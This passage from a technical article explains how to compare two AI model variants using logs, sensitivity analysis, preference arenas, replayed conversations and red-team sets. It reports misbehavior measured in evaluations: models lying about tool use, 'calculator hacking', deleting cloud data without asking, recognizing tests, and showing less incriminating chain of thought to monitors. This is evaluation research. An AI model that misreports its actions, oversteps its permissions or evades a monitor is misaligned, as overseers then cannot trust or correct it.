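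A company can avoid this dilemma by having the router assign a small share of prompts at random and log the probabilities. With 5% of prompts assigned by coin flip, every prompt has at least a 2.5% chance of going to each variant. The weights can reach 40, so the comparison needs many prompts, but the evaluator knows the weights exactly.

Adjusting for the choice of model is harder when users pick it from a menu, because they know things about their task that they do not type. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough for this adjustment. They suggest sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a finding.

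### Matched pairs and Rosenbaum's calculation

An evaluator can also build pairs from a log by matching each prompt that A answered with the most similar prompt that B answered. Similar prompts might share a language and task type and have close embeddings.

The matching rule affects which population the result describes. In the easy/hard example, if the evaluator matches within grades and uses each prompt only once, there are at most 200 easy pairs and 200 hard pairs, and the average difference is 7.5 points. If the evaluator instead matches every prompt that B answered, reusing A's prompts where necessary, the average is 9 points, the same as if both variants had been run on B's prompts.

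*Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) explains that matched data can be analyzed like a randomized experiment if the matching is exact and there are no hidden causes. It warns that researchers can rarely rule out hidden causes, and that units that look similar may have had quite different chances of treatment. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a way to calculate how much hidden bias would make it plausible that the treatment had no effect.

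Suppose the matched pairs include 115 discordant ones, and B passed in 70 of them. These are the counts from the earlier example of McNemar's test, but now the two prompts in a pair are only similar. Let π₁ and π₂ be the chances that each prompt in a pair went to B. Rosenbaum's method assumes that their odds differ by at most a factor Γ (gamma):

**1/Γ ≤ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ≤ Γ.**

If Γ is 1, the two prompts were equally likely to be the one that went to B. If Γ is 1.2, one prompt's odds of going to B could have been up to 20% higher than the other's because of differences the matching didn't account for.

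Now suppose the choice of variant makes no difference, so each prompt would pass or fail whichever variant answered it. A discordant pair then favors B if its passing prompt happened to go to B. With no hidden bias the chance of this is one half. With hidden bias it is at most Γ / (1 + Γ), which occurs if the hidden factor always steers the passing prompt to B. The worst-case p-value is the chance of 70 or more successes in 115 tries at that probability. In the usual approximation,

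**z = (70 − 115q) / √(115q(1 − q)), where q = Γ / (1 + Γ),**

and the one-sided p-value is the area of the normal curve above z.

| Γ | Largest chance that a discordant pair favors B | Worst-case p-value | Worst-case p-value, exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The finding stays significant at the 5% level if Γ is 1.1, but not if it is 1.2. The limit is about 1.14 with the approximation and 1.12 with the exact test. The R function binarysens, written by Luke Keele, does this calculation from the two discordant counts. Its built-in example comes from a study of smoking, with 110 discordant pairs in one direction and 12 in the other. That result stays significant until Γ is above 5.

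The limits in other matched studies vary widely. *Causal inferences and real-world evidence*, which compares two prostate cancer drugs, reports an average limit of 1.14 across its 26 significant effects and advises interpreting them cautiously. *Food choice mimicry on a large university campus*, which examines whether people copy what their companions buy, reports limits from 1.43 for a pastry with a breakfast drink to 7.22 for a condiment with lunch.

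To judge whether a Γ of 1.2 is plausible, it helps to split it into two effects. A hidden factor has to affect both the choice of variant and the outcome. If it multiplies the odds of going to B by λ, and the odds of being the prompt that passes in a discordant pair by δ, then

**Γ = (λδ + 1) / (λ + δ).**

This formula reproduces the examples in the manual for Rosenbaum's software, where a λ of 6 and a δ of 8 are equivalent to a Γ of 3.5. A Γ of 1.2 corresponds to a factor that doubles the odds of choosing B and multiplies the odds of passing by 1.75. User habits could easily have effects that large. In the approval example, lenient users' odds of choosing A are 16 times those of strict users, and their odds of approving an answer are 9 times as high. A pair with one user of each kind therefore has a Γ of 145/25, or 5.8.

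That bias would favor A, however, so it could not explain a lead for B. The worst-case calculation assumes that the hidden factor favors the model that came out ahead. A router that sends harder prompts to B also biases the comparison against B, so a lead for B in its logs is more credible than the calculation suggests, as long as no other hidden factor favors B.

A longer log would raise the limit on Γ, but not indefinitely. With ten times as many discordant pairs in the same proportions, the limit would rise from about 1.14 to 1.4. With unlimited data, it would approach 70/45, or about 1.56. Rosenbaum calls this large-sample limit the design sensitivity and recommends using it to choose between study designs.

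The method can also be too pessimistic. Prompts rarely match exactly, and *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) shows that the worst case often contradicts the differences still visible between the matched groups. Excluding worst cases that contradict these differences gives a less conservative answer.

Another difficulty is that Γ must bound the bias in every pair. If a hidden rule sent even one prompt to B with certainty, the true Γ is infinite, even if all the other pairs are balanced. *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) therefore seeks to describe the average bias across pairs. The problem matters for routers because they often follow fixed rules.

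### Adding a small randomized experiment

Sensitivity analysis shows how fragile a finding is but does not correct it. Correcting it requires data in which neither users nor routers chose the variant. Jin and Syrgkanis study what an evaluator can do with three sources of data: a large log, a small experiment that assigns variants at random and collects scores from users, and replay, which generates new answers to recorded prompts.

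They divide the problem into two parts. Replay shows what each variant would have answered, but it can't show how users would have scored that answer. The experiment supplies the scores. Let r(x, m) be the average score in the experiment for answer m to prompt x. Then

**value of a variant on prompt x = average of r(x, m) over the answers m that the variant gives to x on replay.**

Averaging this over the prompts in the target population gives the variant's overall value, and subtracting A's value from B's gives the target average E[d]. The result depends on five assumptions.

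| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The experiment assigns variants at random. | Users can switch back to the model they prefer. |
| Replay produces the answers the variant would give in real use, and the experiment covers answers like these. | The live system used search results that nobody saved. |
| For the same prompt, answer and kind of user, scores follow the same pattern in the log, the experiment and real use. | People rate more carefully when they know they are in an experiment. |
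| Hidden traits of the user affect the answer only through the prompt. | The user steers the model over several turns. |
| The experiment's prompts come from the target population. | Only users of the free version took part. |

Their model also assumes that the variant affects the score only through its answer. This would be false if users gave higher ratings because the variant had a famous name or replied faster, so the experiment should hide the variant's name where possible.

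Because assignment is random and the answer depends only on the prompt and the variant, the users who see a given answer in the experiment are a fair sample of those who send that prompt, so self-selection does not bias their average score. The proof then uses the third assumption to apply this score to real use, the second to get the right mix of answers, and the fifth to get the right mix of prompts.

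This proof does not use the log. In the approval example, users approved 82% of A's answers and 58% of B's. This could happen because lenient users chose A, or because the two groups of users were identical and A is 24 points better. Both situations can produce the same records of prompts, answers and scores, so no analysis of those records can distinguish them, however long the log is. Replay alone doesn't help, because it produces answers without user scores. If leniency explains the gap, half of each variant's users in the experiment would be lenient, and both variants would get about 70% approval.

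If the experiment includes both variants and is large enough, the evaluator can compare their average scores. But distinguishing a 75% pass rate from an 80% one takes roughly 1,090 prompts per variant, and random assignment annoys users who wanted a particular model. With a smaller experiment, the evaluator can fit a statistical model of r(x, m) and apply it to replayed answers. The log may help fit the statistical model more accurately.

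Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of doing this on summaries of 48 difficult news articles. Of the 20 summarizers, 16 paired a prompt with a Gemma 3 model, and four were simple programs that copy sentences from the article. A language model scored every summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user weighted these qualities differently. A program simulated the routing by sampling a "log" in which user type influenced the choice of summarizer, and an "experiment" in which the choice was random.

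Each method then recommended a summarizer for unseen articles. Its regret was the gap between the best available score and the recommended summarizer's score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Logged cases | Randomized labels | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best log-assisted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
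| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

With only 20 randomized labels, one per summarizer on average, the log helped. With 200, the experiment did slightly better without it.

These differences are small, and some may be noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its regret should not depend on the log's length, yet with 20 labels it was 0.0170 in one setting and 0.0140 in the other. Each of the 30 repetitions tested only about ten articles. The "best log-assisted method" in each row was also picked after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. With 2,000 logged cases and 20 labels, an uncorrected method that used only the log tied for best. The simulated confounding was apparently too mild to harm recommendations much, and confounding from real users could be more severe.

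Comparing two variants is closer to estimating each summarizer's average score than to recommending a summarizer. With 20,000 logged cases, the log-only estimates of average scores had a typical error of 0.048. A doubly robust correction from the experiment reduced this to 0.046 with 100 randomized labels and 0.031 with 800. The most accurate method, with an error of about 0.02, used extra labels in the log to learn a compact description of the prompts and answers, but took the scores only from the experiment. It was also the worst of the six methods at recommending summarizers.

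In a second test, on software fixes, the best method depended on how heavily the score weighted working code relative to tidy changes. Jin and Syrgkanis conclude that no method is best everywhere and that a live randomized test should confirm any deployment decision. Their theory covers only single exchanges.

### Public preference arenas

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models, and votes for the better one. Each vote is a paired comparison, and the site picks the two models at random, which avoids the confounding that arises when users choose their own model.

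The ranking is not a single paired comparison, because it pools votes from many prompts and opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength θ and assumes

**chance that B beats A = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_A − θ_B)).**

Two models can be ranked without a direct comparison if both have been compared with a third. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A was compared with model C only on coding prompts and B only on casual chat. C is weak at coding, so A wins 75% of its votes against C, while B wins 50%. The ranking then implies that A would beat B 75% of the time, although voters would split evenly between them on any prompt.

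This problem disappears if every pair of models is equally likely to be compared on every prompt. In practice, models are added and retired, and the mix of prompts may change in the meantime. Frauen and colleagues note that preference datasets compare only a sparse subset of pairs, and that this subset depends on how the pairs are chosen.

An evaluator with access to the votes can restore the pairing by keeping only those that compare A with B, but there may not be many. The test set in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 41,507 votes on 34 models, an average of 74 per pair. With 74 votes, the standard error of a win rate is about 6 percentage points.

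The prompts also come from whoever visits the site, and only 0.6% of them are about SQL, a database language. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which means collecting around a million votes in total. They instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict the strength of 130 models on any prompt. Averaging these predictions over a company's own prompts gives a ranking for that company's target population.

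Their method predicted votes much better than the overall ranking did. Its gain over the ranking was several times the ranking's gain over treating every outcome as equally likely. Some of the method's gain may come from predicting ties, since voters can also call the answers equally good or equally bad. But the gain also suggests that which model wins depends heavily on the prompt, so a company whose prompts differ from the site's may get a different winner.

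## Replaying recorded conversations with a new variant

In a replay, the evaluator removes the old variant's answer from a recorded conversation and has the new variant answer instead. This is especially useful before a release, when no user has talked to the new variant yet.

OpenAI has tested the method on its own releases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used replays to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with how often it did after release.

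### From a recorded conversation to a forecast

Let A be the model in use and B the candidate to replace it. The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from A's recent conversations, giving each message the same chance. Keep the conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have B write the next answer in an environment that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
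3. Search B's answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and apply it to B's answers. The share of answers with that misbehavior is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same procedure to B's real conversations and compare the rates.

Prompts are drawn from individual user messages, so a conversation with 20 user messages has 20 chances to contribute a prompt. The target population is therefore user messages, and people who have long conversations get more weight.

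The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from four OpenAI reasoning models, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

For GPT-5.4, a model judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior, including hateful content and lying about tool use. The team registered its first forecasts before the release in March 2026. It then improved the replay software and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

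Step 5 also requires the replay software to stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed this software too much in the meantime.

Replayed conversations are also harder to recognize as tests. Models often recognize purpose-built tests and may respond to them differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each group of purpose-built tests. If one variant recognizes tests more often than the other, a purpose-built test could make that variant look safer than it is.

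### How the forecasts compared with real rates

The study compared replay with a set of "challenging prompts," which OpenAI had collected because earlier models misbehaved on them. For each of three successive releases, both methods predicted whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 cases, replay was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

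Among the 13 large changes, replay correctly predicted five that the challenging prompts got wrong, and the reverse never happened. This difference is not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06), and changes from the same release are not independent. Three of the five involved extremist content, where no model failed on any challenging prompt, so those prompts could not predict a change. Of the 10 changes that did not involve extremist content, replay correctly predicted 9 and the challenging prompts 7.

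For the rates themselves, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times. A real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come with a forecast of about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger, as these figures for GPT-5.4 show:

| Incidents per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
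| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that a replay would have revealed it before that release. But their forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

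Overall, replay did not predict GPT-5.4's behavior better than simply assuming it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The study scored each forecast by how improbable the observed counts would be if the forecast were correct. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether replay was better). The April forecasts had looked better (p = 0.20) until the team found that it had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

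Replay also scored better on average than rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The paper doesn't treat this as confirmation of its hypothesis, because the team had corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the results.

Replay had a smaller error than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast of no change had the smaller error in 6 of the 9 categories where the rate changed less. Evaluators can't use this split to decide when to trust replay, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. A forecast of no change is also, by definition, off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category in the first group.

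The paper reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others in every model. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

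### A shared history still comes from one variant

If both variants answer the same recorded prompt, the comparison on that prompt is fair. But variant A wrote the earlier answers in the conversation, and the user wrote each later message in response to variant A.

Variant A's replies in the recorded conversations affect which prompts are available to replay with variant B. If A misunderstood a request and the user corrected A, the correction becomes a prompt in the replay, although B might have understood the request the first time. Users who got a poor first answer may also have left, so the later turns may come mostly from people who were content with A. If the target population is B's future traffic, the replay includes too many of the situations that A tends to create and omits those that only B would create.

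A's earlier answers can also influence what B writes next. If A has already helped with a harassing message, B may keep helping even though it would have refused at the start, or it may stop where A would have continued. The replay measures how B behaves after A's answers, which may differ from how it behaves after its own.

No model answer comes before the first message in a conversation, so the difference between the variants on first messages is worth reporting separately. These messages can still change after a release, because people may bring harder problems to a model they believe is better.

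If both variants are already in use, the evaluator can replay conversations recorded with A and conversations recorded with B, testing both variants on each set. If B leads on both sets, its lead does not depend on which set the evaluator used. Before B is released, only the developer's own staff may have had conversations with it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes replaying coding sessions by the company's staff, some recorded with GPT-5.4 and others with a near-final version of GPT-5.5.

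### History error and environment error

A forecast can be wrong because A's histories differ from the ones B will meet, or because the replay environment differs from the real product. After the release, developers can separate the two by also replaying B on its own real conversations:

**forecast / real rate = (B's rate on A's histories / B's rate on B's histories) × (B's rate on B's histories / B's real rate).**

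The first factor is the history error, because the model and the replay software are the same on both sides and only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, because the same model answers the same kind of conversation, once in the replay and once in the product. The factors can cancel partly or completely. If A's histories double the measured rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is correct.

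For GPT-5.4, the environment was the main source of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues report that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product, which they have since fixed.

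Histories can still matter. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive models from one developer, serving the same users in the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would work after a large change in model capabilities. Histories also go out of date. Rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the system prompt then. The researchers therefore suggest drawing prompts from the most recent traffic.

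Before a release, developers can check the replay environment by rerunning variant A on its own conversations and comparing its new answers with the logged ones. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 and reports in the GPT-5.6 card that the median error was a factor of 1.2.

### Generate new answers from both variants

These results suggest that the evaluator should generate new answers from both A and B in the same environment, rather than compare B's replayed answers with A's logged ones. The study did not set out to test this inference. Generating both sets of answers anew removes whatever part of the environment error affects both variants equally, whereas comparing against logged answers includes the whole error.

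For harassment, GPT-5.2's rate was 56.0 per 100,000 in the logs but 37.6 in a replay, where GPT-5.4's rate was 36.5. Almost all of the apparent 35% improvement from GPT-5.2's logged rate to GPT-5.4's replayed rate therefore came from the environment. The real rate then rose by 13%.

Replaying both variants, instead of taking the old variant's rate from the log, helped modestly across the 27 cases of disallowed content. The predicted change was off by a median factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.6 using the logged rate. Both methods got the direction right in 20 cases. Replaying both variants did not reduce the average error, probably because the second replay adds noise when a behavior is rare. It also does not help when replay affects the two variants differently, for example if a faulty browser tool hurts the variant that browses more.

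OpenAI's recent system cards follow this approach. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared one replay with another "to remove the role of confounders in our pipeline." It found two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed mental-health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The evidence for both is weak because OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing several categories. It also used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of answers as independent and so makes no use of any pairing of the prompts.

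### Simulating tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, reading files, running programs and sending requests over the network. An evaluator who replays the session with B has to supply the results of B's calls. The original files and services may have changed since the recording, and connecting an untested model to live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to predict.

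Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the results of tool calls. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could see the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time of the session, look up real tool results from other sessions, and use read-only access to network services.

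The team measured realism by showing a model judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about chance. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, most rates of misbehavior were also close to those in the real sessions.

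A score near 50% shows that this judge could not tell the two apart, but the team had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator against that judge. The simulator may also be less accurate for one variant than for the other. It can return the recorded result when B makes the same call as A did, but it has to predict the result when B makes a different call. These errors do not cancel when both variants run in the same simulator, and they are likely to be largest where the variants differ most.

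OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a paired comparison in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's.

OpenAI does not say how many tasks the monitor flagged for both models, so the number it flagged for each model alone is unknown. But those two counts must differ by 39 and add up to at most 107, so McNemar's statistic is at least 39²/107, or 14.2. If the tasks are roughly independent, the difference is unlikely to be noise (p < 0.001).

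The comparison could still be biased. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That is reassuring, but excluding tasks based on what the models wrote can cause bias in the same way as dropping prompts after a late safety flag. The simulation was also less convincing than in the earlier study, with the judge choosing it as real 42.6% of the time.

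The monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehavior than Sol's. It checks the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before acting, for misbehavior, and according to the same card, Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor were less than half as sensitive to Astra's misbehavior as to Sol's, that would explain the whole gap. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitors, so it does not show how much less sensitive the monitor was to Astra's misbehavior on ordinary coding tasks. A comparison needs the monitor's detection rate for each variant, a figure like the one in the GPT-5.5 card, where OpenAI reports that its monitor at the time caught 97.6% of severe cases in repeated runs on 21 internal transcripts.

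### Long tasks and later turns

A replay that stops after one answer leaves out what would have followed. In a long task, each step depends on earlier ones, so small differences can accumulate. Suppose A performs each step correctly 98% of the time and B 99%, and one mistake ruins the task. In a replay of single steps, B leads by 1 point. On a 50-step task, A succeeds 36.4% of the time (0.98⁵⁰) and B 60.5% (0.99⁵⁰), so B leads by about 24 points.

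The gap could also shrink if A corrects its own mistakes more often than B, because A may then finish as many tasks as B despite making more errors. Single-step replays on A's histories cannot show this, because B never has to continue from its own mistakes.

In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting the rate of misbehavior in single ChatGPT answers, so the finding may not apply to forecasting whether an agent completes a long task.

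For long tasks, the evaluator can pair runs by their starting point. A and B each receive the same task in identical copies of the environment, work until they finish, and get one score for the result. Their histories will diverge, but that is part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure, because everything after the start counts as the variant's response. Each task gives one difference in score, however many steps the variants took. The evaluator may need to repeat the runs because early random choices can lead to very different outcomes.

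Later turns in a conversation also need a user to respond to the model. OpenAI tests its models on mental-health topics with simulated users who do this, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. A paired comparison should score each conversation as a whole or first average the message scores within it. Otherwise, scenarios where a variant holds longer conversations get more weight. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the results do not measure how often either variant would fail with ordinary people.

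### Replaying public conversations

Only developers can replay their private logs. Outside evaluators can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. When evaluators replay two current models on these conversations, neither model has the advantage of continuing its own answers, but the requests are two to three years old.

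Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

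Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. For each kind of misbehavior, they ranked the models by their rates in WildChat and by their real rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. This makes sense because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

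Outside evaluators usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for deception and similar misbehavior from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, and accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty.

Researchers can also use WildChat to compare models from different developers on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 decide whether each answer contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated alignment tests, the ranking from the replays matched Petri's almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so the agreement doesn't rule out a shared preference.

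### Behavior too rare for a replay

Most of the behavior in these studies is rare, so comparing two variants takes many prompts. Suppose A misbehaves on 10 prompts in 100,000 and B on 15. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 785,000 prompts if the variants never misbehave on the same prompt. If B misbehaves on every prompt where A does, it takes about 157,000.

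OpenAI says its replays could not measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To study such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the prompts likely to cause them, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The correction requires knowing each prompt's probability of being included in the sample, and people who save prompts because a model failed on them usually don't know it.

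## When the red-team set was built from one variant's failures

Red-teamers usually save the prompts that make a model misbehave. If they worked on variant A, the saved set is a list of A's failures. Running both variants on this list gives a properly paired comparison, but it favors B because the list covers A's weak spots and misses most of B's.

### Two equally safe variants

Suppose a red team has 1,000 prompts. Variant A is weakest on prompts about drugs, variant B is weakest on prompts about fraud, and neither fails on the rest.

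| | Prompts | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Prompts on which A fails in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 100 | 60% | 20% | 60 |
| Fraud | 100 | 20% | 60% | 20 |
| Other | 800 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 8% | 8% | 80 |

The team runs every prompt once on A and keeps the 80 or so on which A fails. An evaluator then gets new answers to these prompts from both variants. A fails on 36 of the 60 drug prompts and 4 of the 20 fraud prompts, or 50% in total. B fails on 12 drug prompts and 12 fraud prompts, or 30%. B looks 20 points safer, although both variants fail on 8% of the full list.

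The bias formula derived earlier gives the same figure. Here d is A's failure rate minus B's, which is +40 points on drug prompts, −40 on fraud prompts and zero on average. The inclusion probability w is A's failure rate. The covariance of w and d is (100 × 0.6 × 40 − 100 × 0.2 × 40) / 1,000, or 1.6 points. Dividing this by the average w of 0.08 gives 20 points.

The error is much larger if the evaluator reruns only B and takes A's results from the log. A's failure rate is then 100%, because the team kept only the prompts A failed on, and the gap is 70 points. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) points out that for any model that makes mistakes, anyone can collect those mistakes into a test set on which it scores zero, so we can't infer the model's ability from that score.

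A also appears to improve. It failed on all 80 prompts in the log but fails on only half of them in the rerun, although nobody has changed it. Some of the logged failures happened by chance and didn't recur. If the developer had patched A between the two runs, they would have credited the patch with this improvement. Measuring a patch's effect therefore requires new answers from the unpatched model as well.

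A null test that compares A's logged answers with a rerun of A reveals this error, because the failure rates differ by 50 points. A null test that compares two new runs of A can't detect the 20-point bias, because both runs have the same failure rate on any set of prompts, apart from noise.

The size of the bias depends on how much the variants' weak spots differ. Let a and b be the two variants' failure rates on a prompt. If their overall rates are equal, the false gap is

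**(variance of a − covariance of a and b) / overall failure rate.**

In the example, the gap is (0.0336 − 0.0176) / 0.08, or 20 percentage points. If both variants fail on the same prompts at the same rates, the covariance equals the variance and the gap is zero. A lightly fine-tuned copy of A will therefore look only slightly safer than A on a set of A's failures, while a model from another developer that is as safe as A may look much safer.

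The size of the bias also depends on the rule for keeping prompts. Red teams often rerun a prompt to confirm a failure before they report it, which is sensible but makes the bias worse. If the team in the example kept only prompts on which A failed three times in a row, it would have about 22 prompts, nearly all about drugs, and a false gap of 37 points. If it instead tried each prompt ten times and kept those with at least one failure, it would have about 189 of the 200 prompts on which A can fail, and the gap would shrink to 2 points.

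### The same effect in real benchmarks

Benchmark builders use this kind of selection to make tests harder, and most of the evidence on it comes from their work. Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four test sets with each of 18 models of that period, such as BERT and RoBERTa, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the questions. They dropped the questions that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few questions met that threshold. Then they scored all 18 models on the remaining questions.

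Stronger filtering models generally left harder questions. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also changed with the filtering model. A model tested on questions it had helped filter usually fell several places and never rose.

Some of the reshuffling is noise, because after the strongest filtering the MNLI scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank. But noise alone would have moved some models up.

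Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in ANLI, a test for which people wrote examples that fooled a particular model. RoBERTa-large was the target in the second and third rounds. Most models scored about as well as guessing on those examples, but RoBERTa-large scored much worse.

Those models are now obsolete, but the effect also appears in recent tests of newer ones. *M-GATE* (2026) measures how well models spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote the sentences, and the test includes only those misjudged by at least two of five models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. *M-GATE* left flagship models off this panel to avoid tailoring the test to the quirks of the models at the top of its leaderboard.

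*M-GATE* measured the bias by rescoring every model on the sentences that would have qualified without a given developer's panel model. Relative to the other models, Meta's gained 0.11, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A gain of 0.11 equals about 5.5 percentage points of accuracy if a model's mistakes are evenly split between good and bad sentences. Google's and OpenAI's models barely changed (+0.02 and −0.01), even though both companies had a model on the panel, so the effect does not always appear.

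The penalty can also affect later versions of a model. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 scored lower because Grok 4.1 Fast was on the panel, although neither of them was. A prompt set built from an old model's failures may therefore be unfair to that model's successor in a comparison with a competitor's model.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how selection can create a lead. Ovcharov took a Ukrainian exam for judges and wanted to remove the items a model could answer without reading the question. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times in random order, and dropped the items it got right at least five times, which left 8,128 of 11,990.

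On the items that remained, Haiku guessed right 20.4% of the time and DeepSeek R1 25.7%. On a sample of the dropped items, Haiku was ahead, 80.0% to 66.5%. Combining the two groups in their original proportions gives about 40% for Haiku and 39% for R1 on the whole exam, so selecting Haiku's failures gave R1 its 5-point lead. The selection also widened GPT-5.6's lead over Haiku from about 21 points to 31.

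Ovcharov also found that the filter lowered scores more for models that tended to pick the same options as Haiku. Across 12 models, the correlation between agreement with Haiku and the drop in score was 0.89. It fell to 0.58 without one small model that chose option A 92% of the time. This fits the formula above, in which a variant that fails on the same prompts as variant A shares its penalty.

### Selecting against several models

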